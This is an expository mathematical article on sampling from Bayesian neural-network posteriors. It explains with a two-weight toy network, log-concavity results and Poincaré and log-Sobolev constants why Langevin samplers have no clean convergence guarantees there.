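# Why Langevin-type samplers lack clean convergence guarantees for neural-network posteriors

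## The posterior over network weights and the samplers that target it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all settings instead, so that its predictions can reflect how much the data leave undecided. The modeller begins with a prior p(w), which expresses how plausible each setting w is before any data arrive (usually a Gaussian centred on zero), and updates it with a dataset D by Bayes' rule:

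p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w), the likelihood, is the probability of the observed data under a network with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior. Nobody can write out the posterior for a network of realistic size, so researchers draw samples from it, mostly with algorithms that follow the gradient of the training loss downhill and add random noise at each step. These are called Langevin algorithms, after the physicist Paul Langevin. Mathematicians have proved how many steps are enough to sample accurately from some kinds of distribution, but they have no comparable result for the posteriors of neural networks, although people run these samplers on networks with millions of weights.

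The denominator in Bayes' rule, the normalising constant p(D), is hard to compute because it is the integral of likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. Approximating this integral on a grid with ten points per weight takes 100 evaluations for a two-weight network. It would take 10 to the power of 11.2 million for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million weights for which Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report sampling results in *Position*. Even if the constant were known, it is unclear how one would use it to produce a sample, as Chewi (2024) remarks in *Log-Concave Sampling*.

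Samplers get round the constant by working with the potential V, which is minus the logarithm of the target density, up to an additive constant. For a network,

V(w) = β · (summed training loss at w) − log p(w)

where the loss on one example is minus the log-probability that the network assigns to it. The factor β is the inverse temperature. Bayes' rule as written above has β = 1; a larger value concentrates the distribution more tightly on low loss, and a smaller value spreads it out. The posterior is then exp(−V(w))/Z for an unknown number Z, which drops out as soon as one takes the gradient ∇V or compares V at two points.

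### A network with two weights

Take the network f(x) = w1·w2·x: one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. Suppose the data have Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a best-fitting slope of exactly 1, and give each weight a standard Gaussian prior. The potential works out, up to a constant, as

V(w1, w2) = (A/2)(w1·w2 − 1)² + (w1² + w2²)/2

with A equal to the sum of the squared inputs divided by σ². Every new data point adds to that sum, so A grows with the amount of data.

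The loss term vanishes wherever w1·w2 = 1, a curve with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Each branch is the floor of a long, curved valley in V. A makes the valley walls steep, while the floor slopes gently because only the prior tilts it. The lowest points are at w1 = w2 = ±√(1 − 1/A), where V is a little under 1. Far along the floor, at (2, ½), V is only about 2.1, so the posterior density there is still about a third of its value at (1, 1).

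Flipping the sign of both weights maps one valley onto the other and leaves the product w1·w2, and so the function the network computes, unchanged. The origin lies between the valleys and is a saddle of V with height A/2. From there, V decreases towards both valleys along the diagonal w1 = w2 and increases along the other diagonal. Any path between the valleys must pass through a point where w1·w2 = 0, and V is at least A/2 at every such point, so the origin is the lowest crossing. Its height increases as data accumulate.

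### What the samples are for

Most users sample the posterior to make predictions. They average the predictions of S sampled networks, p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s), and use the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty about the weights. In the toy network with A = 100, the sampled slopes w1·w2 scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the sampled outputs at x = 10 scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of about 1.

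Others use samples to measure the loss landscape itself. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent that governs how fast the volume of near-optimal weights around a minimum shrinks as the allowed excess loss goes to zero. For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions it is d/2. On the toy network's valley floor, the loss alone gives ½ instead of the 1 of a two-dimensional bowl, because the loss is flat in one direction. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) estimates the LLC by sampling near a chosen point w0, with a Gaussian term that keeps the weights close to it. The estimate is β times the average amount by which the summed loss exceeds its value at w0. Researchers have used such estimates to follow how the behaviour of language models with 100 million weights changes during training.

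### The update rules

The samplers descend from a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion:

dX = −∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

The gradient term pushes X toward lower V, and the Brownian motion B adds random noise. Under mild conditions, exp(−V)/Z is the only stationary density, meaning that once X has this distribution, it keeps it. A computer has to simulate this process in discrete steps, each with step size h and a fresh vector ξ of standard Gaussian noise.

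The unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA), also called Langevin Monte Carlo, repeats

w ← w − h∇V(w) + √(2h) ξ

In the toy network with A = 100 and h = 0.001, a step from (1, 1) moves each weight by 0.001 through the gradient and by about 0.045 through the noise. At (1.1, 1.1), slightly up the valley wall, the gradient is 24 times as strong. The chain moves back and forth between the walls and drifts slowly along the valley floor.

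Because ULA has no accept/reject step, it is biased. For any fixed step size h, it converges to a distribution slightly different from the target. On a one-dimensional standard Gaussian with h = 0.1, for example, it converges to a variance of about 1.05 instead of 1. The bias typically shrinks in proportion to h, as Gabrié (2026) notes in a review of these methods in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*. The Metropolis-adjusted version, MALA, treats each ULA step as a proposal and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of target densities and on how likely the reverse move would be. This removes the bias at every step size, but larger steps are rejected more often.

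Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) came from Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. The exact gradient requires a pass through all N training examples. SGLD estimates it from a random minibatch of n:

w ← w − h ĝ(w) + √(2h) ξ, where ĝ(w) = −∇log p(w) + (N/n) · (gradient of the loss summed over the minibatch)

SGLD leaves out the accept/reject step, which would need the whole dataset again. Welling and Teh justified this by shrinking h towards zero. The injected noise has variance 2h, while the minibatch error adds variance proportional to h², so for small h the injected noise dominates and an accept/reject step would rarely reject. They roughly estimated that a sampler in that regime needs on the order of N/n steps, or one pass through the data, to cross the posterior. The estimate treats the posterior as a single Gaussian-like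 peak, but even the toy network's posterior has two peaks.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the weights a momentum p, drawn afresh from a standard Gaussian at the start of each iteration. It then repeats the following "leapfrog" moves L times:

p ← p − (h/2)∇V(w); w ← w + h p; p ← p − (h/2)∇V(w)

Because the momentum persists, the weights travel a long way in one direction, whereas ULA would move them back and forth. At the end HMC accepts the new point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = V(w) + |p|²/2 is the total energy. Exact dynamics would conserve H, so this step only corrects the discretisation error. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, notes that HMC's first statistical application was to neural networks.

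Most large-scale work on neural networks now omits the Metropolis correction. Sommer and Rügamer argue that in high dimension it rejects so many proposals that the chain barely moves, and that a bad starting point or too few samples usually does more damage than the discretisation bias. Their judgement comes from practice and assumes a small enough step size. The correction also doesn't fix slow movement between regions. Gabrié classes HMC as a local sampler that struggles to cross energy barriers, despite its long trajectories.

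### Measuring the error

A statement about convergence needs a measure of how far the distribution ρ of the sampler's output lies from the target π. Three are standard:

- Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that ρ and π give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ρ from π is the average of log(ρ/π) over points drawn from ρ. It is large when the sampler spends time in places that the target makes very improbable.
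- The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to rearrange ρ into π by moving probability mass about. The common version, 2-Wasserstein, takes the square root of the average squared distance moved.

Suppose a sampler reproduces one valley of the toy network perfectly and never enters the other. Its averaged predictions are exactly right, but its total variation error is ½, since it gives probability 1 to a half-plane whose posterior probability is ½. Its KL divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Its 2-Wasserstein distance is about 2 when A is large, because half the mass must move about 2.8 units to the opposite valley.

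Researchers also use the Rényi divergence, which is stricter than KL. According to *Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* (2021), it is useful because a bound in Rényi divergence implies bounds in all three measures above.

### What counts as a clean guarantee

A clean convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds the number of steps after which a sampler's output is within a tolerance ε of the target in a specified error measure. The bound has explicit constants and grows at most polynomially in the dimension and the amount of data, and the target is known to meet the theorem's assumptions. Chewi's textbook gives a model example for ULA on a target with a strongly convex potential. About κd/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the square root of the KL divergence below ε, where d is the dimension and κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to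 the smallest.

Each requirement rules out a kind of unhelpful bound. A bound of e^A steps for the toy network would be a theorem with an explicit constant, but at A = 100 it would allow more than 10⁴³ steps. A polynomial bound doesn't help the user if it depends on a quantity nobody can estimate for their network.

Asymptotic results are much weaker because they give no number of steps. The Langevin diffusion is known to converge to its stationary distribution as time goes to infinity, even for many badly behaved potentials, including the toy network's. Neal similarly states that the HMC chain will typically converge to its target in the limit. Even this can fail, since on a standard Gaussian a trajectory of length 2π returns the chain to its starting point every time. Welling and Teh gave what they called an intuitive argument for SGLD, assuming that the step sizes go to zero and the gradient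 varies smoothly. They tested the method on a Gaussian mixture, logistic regression and independent component analysis, but not on neural networks. In *A Dynamical System View of Langevin-Based Non-Convex Sampling*, Karimi, Hsieh and Krause (2022) proved convergence in Wasserstein distance for a wide class of Langevin schemes on non-convex potentials, again without a step count. They describe the generic problem as NP-hard, with convergence "asymptotic at best".

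### Why no clean guarantee covers network posteriors

The argument has three steps.

1. The known proofs of a step count assume something about the target's shape, about the smoothness of V, and, for SGLD, about the accuracy of the gradient estimates. Chewi and Wibisono (2026), in *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, summarise the position on shape. If the potential is convex, or the target satisfies an isoperimetric inequality (roughly, it has no severe bottleneck), step counts are polynomial in the dimension and in the constants of the inequality. With smoothness alone, simple worst-case examples force any algorithm to evaluate the potential exponentially many times.

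2. Network posteriors break these assumptions, or nobody has shown that they meet them with constants of a useful size. The toy network is not convex, since V is higher at the origin than at the two minima on either side of it. Its potential is a polynomial of degree four, so the gradient grows like the cube of the distance from the origin, and the usual smoothness assumption allows only linear growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove the general version for deep linear networks, which are networks without nonlinearities: with N layers, the loss has degree 2N. For networks with nonlinear layers they call the assumptions likely incompatible with the loss landscape, which is a weaker claim than a proof.

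3. It follows that no known theorem gives a useful step count for the posterior of a general neural network.

This conclusion concerns only what people have proved and leaves open how the samplers behave. The theorems' assumptions are sufficient conditions, so a sampler may do well on a target that violates all of them. Exponential lower bounds apply to the hardest member of a large class of distributions, and nobody has shown that trained networks are among the hard cases. Hitchcock and Hoogland recover known LLC values in deep linear networks of up to about 100 million weights, using samplers that no theorem covers. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that no one can guarantee convergence on large networks with a realistic amount of computation, but they report predictions that match or beat those from ensembles of separately trained networks.

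## Log-concavity: the condition that gives clean rates

Clean guarantees exist for targets whose potential V is convex, meaning that the straight line joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For a smooth V, this means that the Hessian ∇²V, the matrix of second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalue at any point. A density with a convex potential is called log-concave. Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions are log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex body, as Kook and Vempala (2025) note in their survey *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities*.

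The step counts depend on two constants. The target is strongly log-concave with constant m > 0 if every eigenvalue of ∇²V(w) is at least m at every w, and log-smooth with constant L if no eigenvalue exceeds L at any w. The condition number κ = L/m is 1 when V is shaped like a round bowl and large when the bowl is long and narrow.

Logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, meets both conditions. The loss on each example is a convex function of a weighted sum of the inputs, with second derivative at most ¼, and sums of convex functions are convex. With a Gaussian prior of precision λ, m is therefore at least λ. L is at most λ plus a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of the summed outer products of the input vectors, which the user can compute before sampling. The one-weight network f(x) = w·x has potential (A/2)(w − 1)² + w²/2, whose curvature is A + 1 everywhere. The potential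 is no longer convex when a product w1·w2 replaces the single weight.

### Two diffusions with the same noise

The convergence proof is short. Run two copies of the Langevin diffusion, X and Y, from different starting points but with the same Brownian motion B. The noise cancels in the difference, which leaves

d(X − Y) = −(∇V(X) − ∇V(Y)) dt

Strong log-concavity with constant m implies (X − Y)·(∇V(X) − ∇V(Y)) ≥ m|X − Y|². The squared distance therefore obeys

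d|X − Y|²/dt ≤ −2m|X − Y|²

and so |X_t − Y_t| ≤ exp(−mt)·|X_0 − Y_0|. Now draw Y_0 from the target π. Y then has distribution π at every later time, because π is stationary. Pair the two starting points so that their average squared distance is as small as possible, and the result is

W2(ρ_t, π) ≤ exp(−mt)·W2(ρ_0, π)

where ρ_t is the distribution of X_t and W2 is the 2-Wasserstein distance.

This bound does not depend on the dimension or on L. If V is convex but m = 0, the same calculation shows only that the copies never move apart, and proving a rate requires a different argument. Where V curves downward, nearby copies can separate, and the proof gives no convergence rate.

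### The bias from finite steps

ULA inherits the contraction. For h ≤ 1/L, two ULA chains with the same noise come closer by a factor of at least 1 − mh at each step, so the chain converges geometrically to its biased limit. On a one-dimensional Gaussian with curvature a, the update is w ← (1 − ha)w + √(2h)ξ, and the variance s settles where s = (1 − ha)²s + 2h. Solving gives

s = 1/(a(1 − ha/2))

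instead of the correct 1/a. If h exceeds 2/a, the chain diverges. In many dimensions the steepest direction therefore caps the step at roughly 1/L, while the shallowest direction needs total time of about 1/m to forget its start. This is why the step count contains a factor κ.

Pedrotti and Whalley (2026) proved in *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm* that, for general strongly log-concave and log-smooth targets, the W2 distance between ULA's limit and the target is at most 6h√(κLd). The constants are explicit, so one can compute the bound for a particular target.

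Suppose there are d = 100 weights, with m = 1 and L = 10, and the chain starts at the minimiser w\* of V. Integration by parts shows that (w − w\*)·∇V(w) averages exactly d under the target. Strong log-concavity makes this quantity at least m|w − w\*|², so the starting distance is at most √(d/m) = 10. Suppose the user wants a final distance of 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per weight. The continuous diffusion is within 0.5 at time ln 20, or about 3. For ULA, Pedrotti and Whalley's recipe sets h = 1/1200, which limits the bias to 0.5, and about 3,700 steps bring the rest of the error below 0.5.

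That figure is conservative because the bound must hold for every target with these constants. On a Gaussian target with curvatures between 1 and 10, the variance formula gives a bias of at most about 0.007 at this step size.

Part of the dependence on dimension comes from the error measure. W2 adds up the errors of all the weights, so a fixed tolerance becomes stricter per weight as d grows. If the tolerance grows like √d, the count in the worked case does not change. Chen, Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models*, measure the error in a few directions at a time. On Gaussian targets this error stays below a bound of order h√L in any dimension. In their experiments with 20-dimensional Bayesian logistic regression, ULA's error in the posterior mean was small when there were far fewer or far more data points than weights, and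 larger when the numbers were similar.

### Step counts since 2017

Arnak Dalalyan and, separately, Alain Durmus and Éric Moulines proved the first W2 bounds of this kind, with a bias of order κ√(hd). Adding up the errors of single steps gives the same order. Each step of ULA departs from the diffusion by about h^(3/2)·L√d, and the errors from roughly the last 1/(mh) steps still matter. If they all pointed the same way, the total would be κ√(hd). Reducing the bias below a tolerance ε (with W2 rescaled by √m to remove units) takes about κ²d/ε² steps. Durmus, with Szymon Majewski and Błażej Miasojedow, reduced this to κd/ε² in 2019.

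Pedrotti and Whalley improve the bound by using the fact that the errors mostly do not point the same way. They split each error into a part that cancels against the next step and a part with mean zero given the past. The sum of the mean-zero parts grows like the square root of the number of steps. The bias becomes proportional to h, and the step count falls to κ√d/ε up to logarithms.

Convexity also helps control discretization error, because each contraction shrinks the errors of earlier steps. In *Improved Bounds for Discretization of Langevin Diffusions*, Mou, Flammarion and colleagues (2019) bounded these errors without assuming convexity. For potentials with suitable smoothness and growth, they showed that the KL divergence between ULA and the diffusion after time T is at most of order h²d²T. The bound does not determine how large T must be for the diffusion to get close to the target,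 and they note that the required T can be exponentially large for targets with several modes.

Methods that correct the bias need much less computation to reach high accuracy, because the computation grows only with powers of log(1/ε). MALA had the best rate for general strongly log-concave and log-smooth targets until *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) improved the powers of both κ and d. A month later, *High-accuracy simulation of Picard HMC, part I* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Gaussian cloud sampler, which follows HMC trajectories on a smoothed version of the target and corrects them by rejection sampling.

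| Method | Gradient evaluations, up to logarithms | Year of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| MALA, from a warm start | κ·d^(1/2) | 2021–22 |
| Exact simulation of Langevin diffusion with momentum | κ^(2/3)·d^(1/3) | 2026 |
| Proximal bouncy particle sampler, from a warm start | κ^(1/2)·d^(1/4) | 2026 |
| Gaussian cloud sampler | κ·d^(1/5) | 2026 |

The Gaussian cloud bound contains log(κd/ε) to the power 13/2. With κ = 10, a million dimensions and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 170 million, so the table's ranking by growth rate doesn't show which sampler to run.

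In September 2026 OpenAI went further for well-conditioned targets. *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity* (2026) states that, for potentials with curvature between 1 and 2 and a known minimiser, a total variation error of 1/10 takes at most a constant times d^ν gradient queries for every fixed ν > 0. The theorem puts no limit on the computation between queries. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result among the manuscripts that an unreleased internal OpenAI model produced. Zhou and Suzuki (2026) then proved in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* that, for the same κ, every sampler needs at least exp(c·(log d)^(1/3)) queries on some target, for a constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any power of log d, whereas Gaussian targets with the same κ need only about log d queries.

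Minibatch gradients add a term to these counts, but the rates stay clean. For SGLD on a strongly log-concave target, *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) gives κ√d/ε plus a term proportional to the gradient noise. That term grows like 1/ε² if only the variance of the noise is bounded, and like 1/ε if its fourth moment is bounded too. *High-accuracy log-concave sampling with stochastic queries* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discretised diffusion with rejection sampling. When the noise has light tails, the number of queries then depends on the accuracy only through logarithms.

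### Unimodal, log-concave and locally Gaussian

All these results assume a convex potential, which is a stronger condition than having one peak. People often run three properties together:

- A density is unimodal if it has a single peak.
- It is log-concave if its potential is convex everywhere. This implies a single peak, possibly with a flat top, and tails that fall at least exponentially fast.
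- It is locally Gaussian if, near a peak, the potential is close to a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in every direction. This concerns only a neighbourhood of the peak.

| Density, up to a constant | Unimodal | Log-concave | Locally Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²/2) | yes | yes | yes |
| exp(−x⁴) | yes | yes | no, the curvature at 0 is zero |
| 1/(1 + x²), the Cauchy density | yes | no | yes |
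| equal mixture of two distant Gaussians | no | no | yes, at each peak |

The Cauchy density has potential log(1 + x²), whose second derivative is 2(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)². This curvature is 2 at the peak and negative wherever |x| > 1, which is where half the probability lies. At x = 1000 the gradient is only 0.002, so a chain that starts there gets almost no push towards the centre. Samplers can also be slow on unimodal targets for reasons unrelated to heavy tails. Zhou and Suzuki constructed targets whose potentials have a single minimiser, at the origin, and proved that any sampler needs a number of queries proportional to κ, where κ is defined with a more general measure of mixing speed in place of 1/m. Strongly log-concave targets in the same dimensions need only about √κ queries from a warm start.

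Kook and Vempala recall the classical theorem that every marginal of a log-concave density is log-concave. So if the exact posterior of a single weight has two peaks, the full posterior is not log-concave. The full posterior might not be log-concave even if every single-weight marginal has only one peak.

### One valley of the toy network

The toy network's two valleys don't fully explain its failure, because each valley alone is also not well behaved. This is true even though V has only one minimum in the region where both weights are positive, which makes the posterior restricted to that region unimodal.

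It is still not log-concave. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the valley floor, where V is about 2.1. At their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.56 and V is about 4.7 for A = 20. If V were convex, it would be at most about 2.1 there. The valley curves, so the straight line between the two points climbs its wall.

The Hessian shows how common this is. On the diagonal w1 = w2, the curvature in the direction that crosses the diagonal is

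A(1 − w1·w2) + 1

which is negative once w1·w2 exceeds 1 + 1/A. At A = 20 that threshold is 1.05, and the product typically varies by about 0.22 under the posterior. Integrating the posterior numerically puts the product above 1.05 in about 29% of samples. Away from the diagonal the threshold is slightly higher, about 1.10 where one weight is four times the other.

More data make this worse, because the threshold approaches 1 at rate 1/A while the spread of the product shrinks only at rate 1/√A. The share of samples above the threshold therefore rises towards one half, and is about 47% at A = 1000.

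The two-diffusion argument needs contraction at every point, so it fails where the curvature is negative. At a product of 1.5 and A = 20, the curvature is −9, so two copies placed close together on either side of the diagonal initially separate at rate 9. Copies may well still come together on average, since the average product is about 0.93, where the curvature across the diagonal is about +2.5. The failure of the proof therefore doesn't show that the sampler is slow inside the valley.

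The valley looks Gaussian very close to its minimum, where the curvatures at A = 20 are 2 along the floor and 38 up the walls. The matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.71 along the floor, but it extends in a straight line while the floor bends. Two standard deviations out, V would have risen by 2 under the Gaussian approximation, but it has actually risen by 12. The curvature along the floor at the minimum is 2 for every A, so the valley never becomes short enough for the bend to be negligible. Even for the Gaussian approximation, κ is A − 1, which grows in proportion to the data.

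## Isoperimetric constants: proofs that do not need log-concavity

The proof with two coupled diffusions fails even inside one valley of the toy network. Other proofs need only an isoperimetric condition on the distribution as a whole, which requires that no region of very low probability separate one large share of the mass from another. Two inequalities express this condition as a number, which replaces 1/m in the convergence bounds.

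### Two measures of a bottleneck

The target π satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant C_P if, for every smooth function f of the weights,

Var_π(f) ≤ C_P · E_π|∇f|²

If C_P is small, a function can therefore vary a lot under π only if it changes where π has mass. Suppose a one-dimensional target has about half its mass to the left of −1, about half to the right of +1, and a millionth in between. Let f be −1 on the left, +1 on the right, and a straight line in the middle. Its variance is about 1, but its slope is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, so its average squared slope is a millionth and C_P must be at least about a million. For a Gaussian with variance s², C_P is s².

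The log-Sobolev inequality with constant C_LS makes a similar demand on densities. For every density ρ,

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ (C_LS/2) · FI(ρ‖π), where FI(ρ‖π) = E_ρ|∇log(ρ/π)|²

Let ρ be the left half of the target above, rescaled to total mass 1 and smoothed at its edge. The ratio ρ/π is 2 wherever ρ has most of its mass, so its logarithm is flat there and the relative Fisher information FI is tiny. The KL divergence is still log 2, so C_LS must be very large.

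The log-Sobolev inequality is stronger than the Poincaré inequality, since C_P ≤ C_LS. If a target is strongly log-concave with constant m, both constants are at most 1/m. The density proportional to exp(−|x|) has C_P = 4 but no finite C_LS. *Optimization, Isoperimetric Inequalities, and Sampling via Lyapunov Potentials* (Chen and Sridharan, 2024) associates the Poincaré inequality with potentials that grow at least linearly and the log-Sobolev inequality with potentials that grow at least quadratically.

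Each inequality yields a convergence rate in a few lines. Under the Langevin diffusion, the density ρ_t evolves as if every point moved with velocity −∇log(ρ_t/π). Differentiating the KL divergence along this motion gives

d/dt KL(ρ_t‖π) = −FI(ρ_t‖π)

The log-Sobolev inequality bounds the right-hand side by −(2/C_LS)·KL(ρ_t‖π), and so

KL(ρ_t‖π) ≤ exp(−2t/C_LS) · KL(ρ_0‖π)

Similarly, the Poincaré inequality implies that the χ² divergence, the average of (ρ/π − 1)² under π, shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2t/C_P). Neither calculation uses convexity.

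The χ² bound is weaker in high dimension because the initial χ² divergence can be very large. For a standard Gaussian target in 1,000 dimensions and a Gaussian starting distribution with variance ½ in every direction, the initial KL divergence is about 97 and the initial χ² divergence is about 10⁶². The log-Sobolev and Poincaré constants are both 1 in this example, but the log-Sobolev bound guarantees a KL divergence below 0.01 by time 4.6, while the Poincaré bound guarantees a χ² divergence below 0.01 only by time 74.

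### From the diffusion to ULA

Discrete steps add an error that the inequalities do not control by themselves. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, showed that log-smoothness is the only extra assumption ULA needs. For a step size h ≤ 1/(4·C_LS·L²), one step of ULA satisfies

KL(ρ_{k+1}‖π) ≤ exp(−h/C_LS) · KL(ρ_k‖π) + 6h²dL²

The last term is the error from holding the gradient fixed during a step. Summed over all steps, these errors form a geometric series and leave a bias of at most 8hdL²·C_LS. To bring the KL divergence below δ, one chooses h small enough that the bias is at most δ/2 and runs the chain until the rest falls below δ/2. This takes about C_LS²·L²·d/δ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

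On a strongly log-concave target this becomes κ²d/δ, a factor κ worse than the best KL rate that uses convexity. In the earlier example with 100 weights, Pedrotti and Whalley's bound gave about 3,700 steps for a W2 distance of 1. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, W2² is at most 2·C_LS·KL, so a KL divergence of ½ guarantees the same accuracy. Vempala and Wibisono's theorem then gives a bound of about two million steps.

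Later work has closed much of this gap. *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds in W_2-Distance with Sqrt(d) Dimension Dependence* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proves that ULA's W2 error is of order h√d under a log-Sobolev inequality and smoothness conditions, which gives about √d/ε steps for a W2 error of ε. This dependence on d and ε matches the best rate for strongly log-concave targets. The paper also covers gradients that grow faster than linearly, but only for modified versions of the algorithm.

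Convergence guarantees for ULA that assume a Poincaré inequality for the target took longer to prove. Vempala and Wibisono had to assume the inequality for ULA's biased limit, a distribution that users know even less about than the target. *Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo from Poincaré to Log-Sobolev* assumes it for the target instead.

Erdogdu and Hosseinzadeh (2020), in *On the Convergence of Langevin Monte Carlo*, noticed that ULA proofs use the diffusion's decay only over the length of one step, where a slow decay like 1/(1 + t) works as well as an exponential one. Their analysis therefore covers smooth potentials that grow only linearly, with a bound of about d⁵/δ steps, compared with d/δ for quadratic growth.

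Log-concavity is thus sufficient for fast sampling but not necessary. Vempala and Wibisono's examples of targets that are not log-concave include a Gaussian with small Gaussian bumps subtracted from it. Some isoperimetric condition is still needed, because the diffusion converges exponentially in χ² from every reasonable start only if the target satisfies a Poincaré inequality. The size of a posterior's Poincaré constant is therefore the useful thing to know. The toy network's constant is finite for every A but, up to powers of A, grows like exp(A/2), where A/2 is the height of the saddle between the valleys.

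### A bounded loss gives a constant of exp(N)

In 1987 Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock proved a rule that produces valid constants for a wide range of non-convex targets. Let V = V0 + g, where the target with potential V0 has a known constant C0 and g is bounded. Then the target with potential V has a constant of at most

C0 · exp(sup g − inf g)

The proof for the Poincaré inequality compares the two densities point by point. Up to normalisation, switching from V0 to V multiplies the density by exp(−g). This multiplies the variance of f by at most exp(−inf g) and the average of |∇f|² by at least exp(−sup g). The normalising constants cancel, so the constant in the inequality worsens by at most a factor of exp(sup g − inf g).

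For a Bayesian neural network, let V0 come from a standard Gaussian prior, so that C0 = 1, and let g be the summed loss. If the loss on each of N examples lies between 0 and 1, then g lies between 0 and N, and the posterior satisfies both inequalities with a constant of at most exp(N). This holds for any architecture, depth, number of weights and labels.

With 10 examples the constant is about 22,000. With 1,000 examples it is about 10⁴³⁴, and Vempala and Wibisono's step count contains its square. The bound is explicit and does not depend on the dimension, but it is too large to be useful for any realistic amount of data. Squared error and cross-entropy are unbounded, so they violate the bound's only assumption unless the user clips them.

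A bound that uses only the range of the loss cannot do much better than the factor exp(N). A loss that is 0 near two separate points and 1 everywhere else creates a barrier of height N, and for large N the true constant then grows like exp(N). A better bound for networks has to use a property of their losses that excludes this case.

Raising the temperature also removes the problem. If the inverse temperature is 1/N, the exponent is at most 1 and the constant is at most e. But the data then have little influence, because the density at any point can differ from the prior density by at most a factor of e.

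### Conditions on the tails

A second way to get a finite constant is to restrict how the potential behaves far from the origin. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, did this for SGLD. They assumed that the loss on each example, f, has a Lipschitz gradient and is (m, b)-dissipative, meaning that

w·∇f(w) ≥ m|w|² − b for every w

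The gradient step then always points partly back towards the origin when w is further than √(b/m) from it. Inside that radius the loss can have any number of valleys. Weight decay is the usual way to make a loss dissipative. If the unregularised loss has gradients no longer than G, adding (λ/2)|w|² gives m = λ/2 and b = G²/(2λ).

Their target is proportional to exp(−βF), where F is the mean loss over the training set. Since β multiplies the mean and not the sum, the ordinary posterior corresponds to β = N. The proof bounds the distance between SGLD and the diffusion, then uses a log-Sobolev inequality to bound the distance between the diffusion and the target. The number of steps is of order

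C_P · β(d + β)/ε⁴ · log⁵(1/ε)

where C_P is the largest Poincaré constant over all possible datasets. With exact gradients, the resulting W2 error is of order C_P·β(d + β)²·ε. Suppose d and β are both 1,000, and set C_P and all the hidden factors to 1. A W2 error of 1 then takes about 10⁵¹ steps.

Dissipativity ensures that C_P is finite, but Chen and Sridharan point out that it can be exponential in the dimension. It can also be exponential in β. *Improved Convergence Rate of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics with Variance Reduction* (2022) gives log-Sobolev constants under two sets of assumptions. With only smoothness and dissipativity, the constant is exponential in β, which for an ordinary posterior means exponential in the number of training examples. It becomes linear in β under further conditions on the second derivatives, which limit how flat the loss can be at its critical points.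 According to Chen and Sridharan, results of this kind hold only when β is at least of order d⁶. For a network with 1,000 weights, that would mean about 10¹⁸ examples.

For this reason, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, avoided the log-Sobolev constant and bounded the expected training loss directly. Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets*, proved that certain regularised two-layer networks satisfy a Poincaré inequality, but their step count still depends on the Poincaré constant.

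Cheng, Chatterji and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Rates for Langevin Monte Carlo in the Nonconvex Setting*, replaced dissipativity with a stronger condition. They required the potential to be L-smooth and to satisfy

(∇V(x) − ∇V(y))·(x − y) ≥ m|x − y|²

for every pair of points more than R apart. ULA then needs about

exp(3LR²/2) · d/ε²

steps for an error of ε in 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the mass has to move. The dependence on dimension is polynomial, as in the log-concave case. The exponential factor is 3.3 million when LR² = 10 and about 10⁶⁵ when LR² = 100.

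The product LR² appears because it limits the height of the barriers. If the gradient is zero at the centre of a ball of radius R and changes at a rate of at most L, the potential varies by at most about LR²/2 inside the ball. The running time is therefore again exponential in the range of the non-convex part, as in Holley and Stroock's rule.

For neural networks, this undermines the polynomial dependence on d. Under a standard Gaussian prior, typical weight vectors lie at a distance of about √d from the origin. If V is non-convex out to that distance, R² is at least of order d, and the factor becomes exponential in the number of weights. L also grows with the number of examples, because V sums the loss over them.

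The toy network satisfies one of these tail conditions: it is dissipative with m = 1 and b = A/2, because w·∇V ≥ |w|² − A/2. Neither theorem covers it, though, because its potential has no finite L. The condition of Cheng and colleagues also fails at every radius. The points (T + a, T − a) and (T − a, T + a) both have coordinate product T² − a², and gradient descent moves them apart whenever this product exceeds 1 + 1/A. This can happen for any a, however large, if T is large enough.

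### Low temperatures and connected minima

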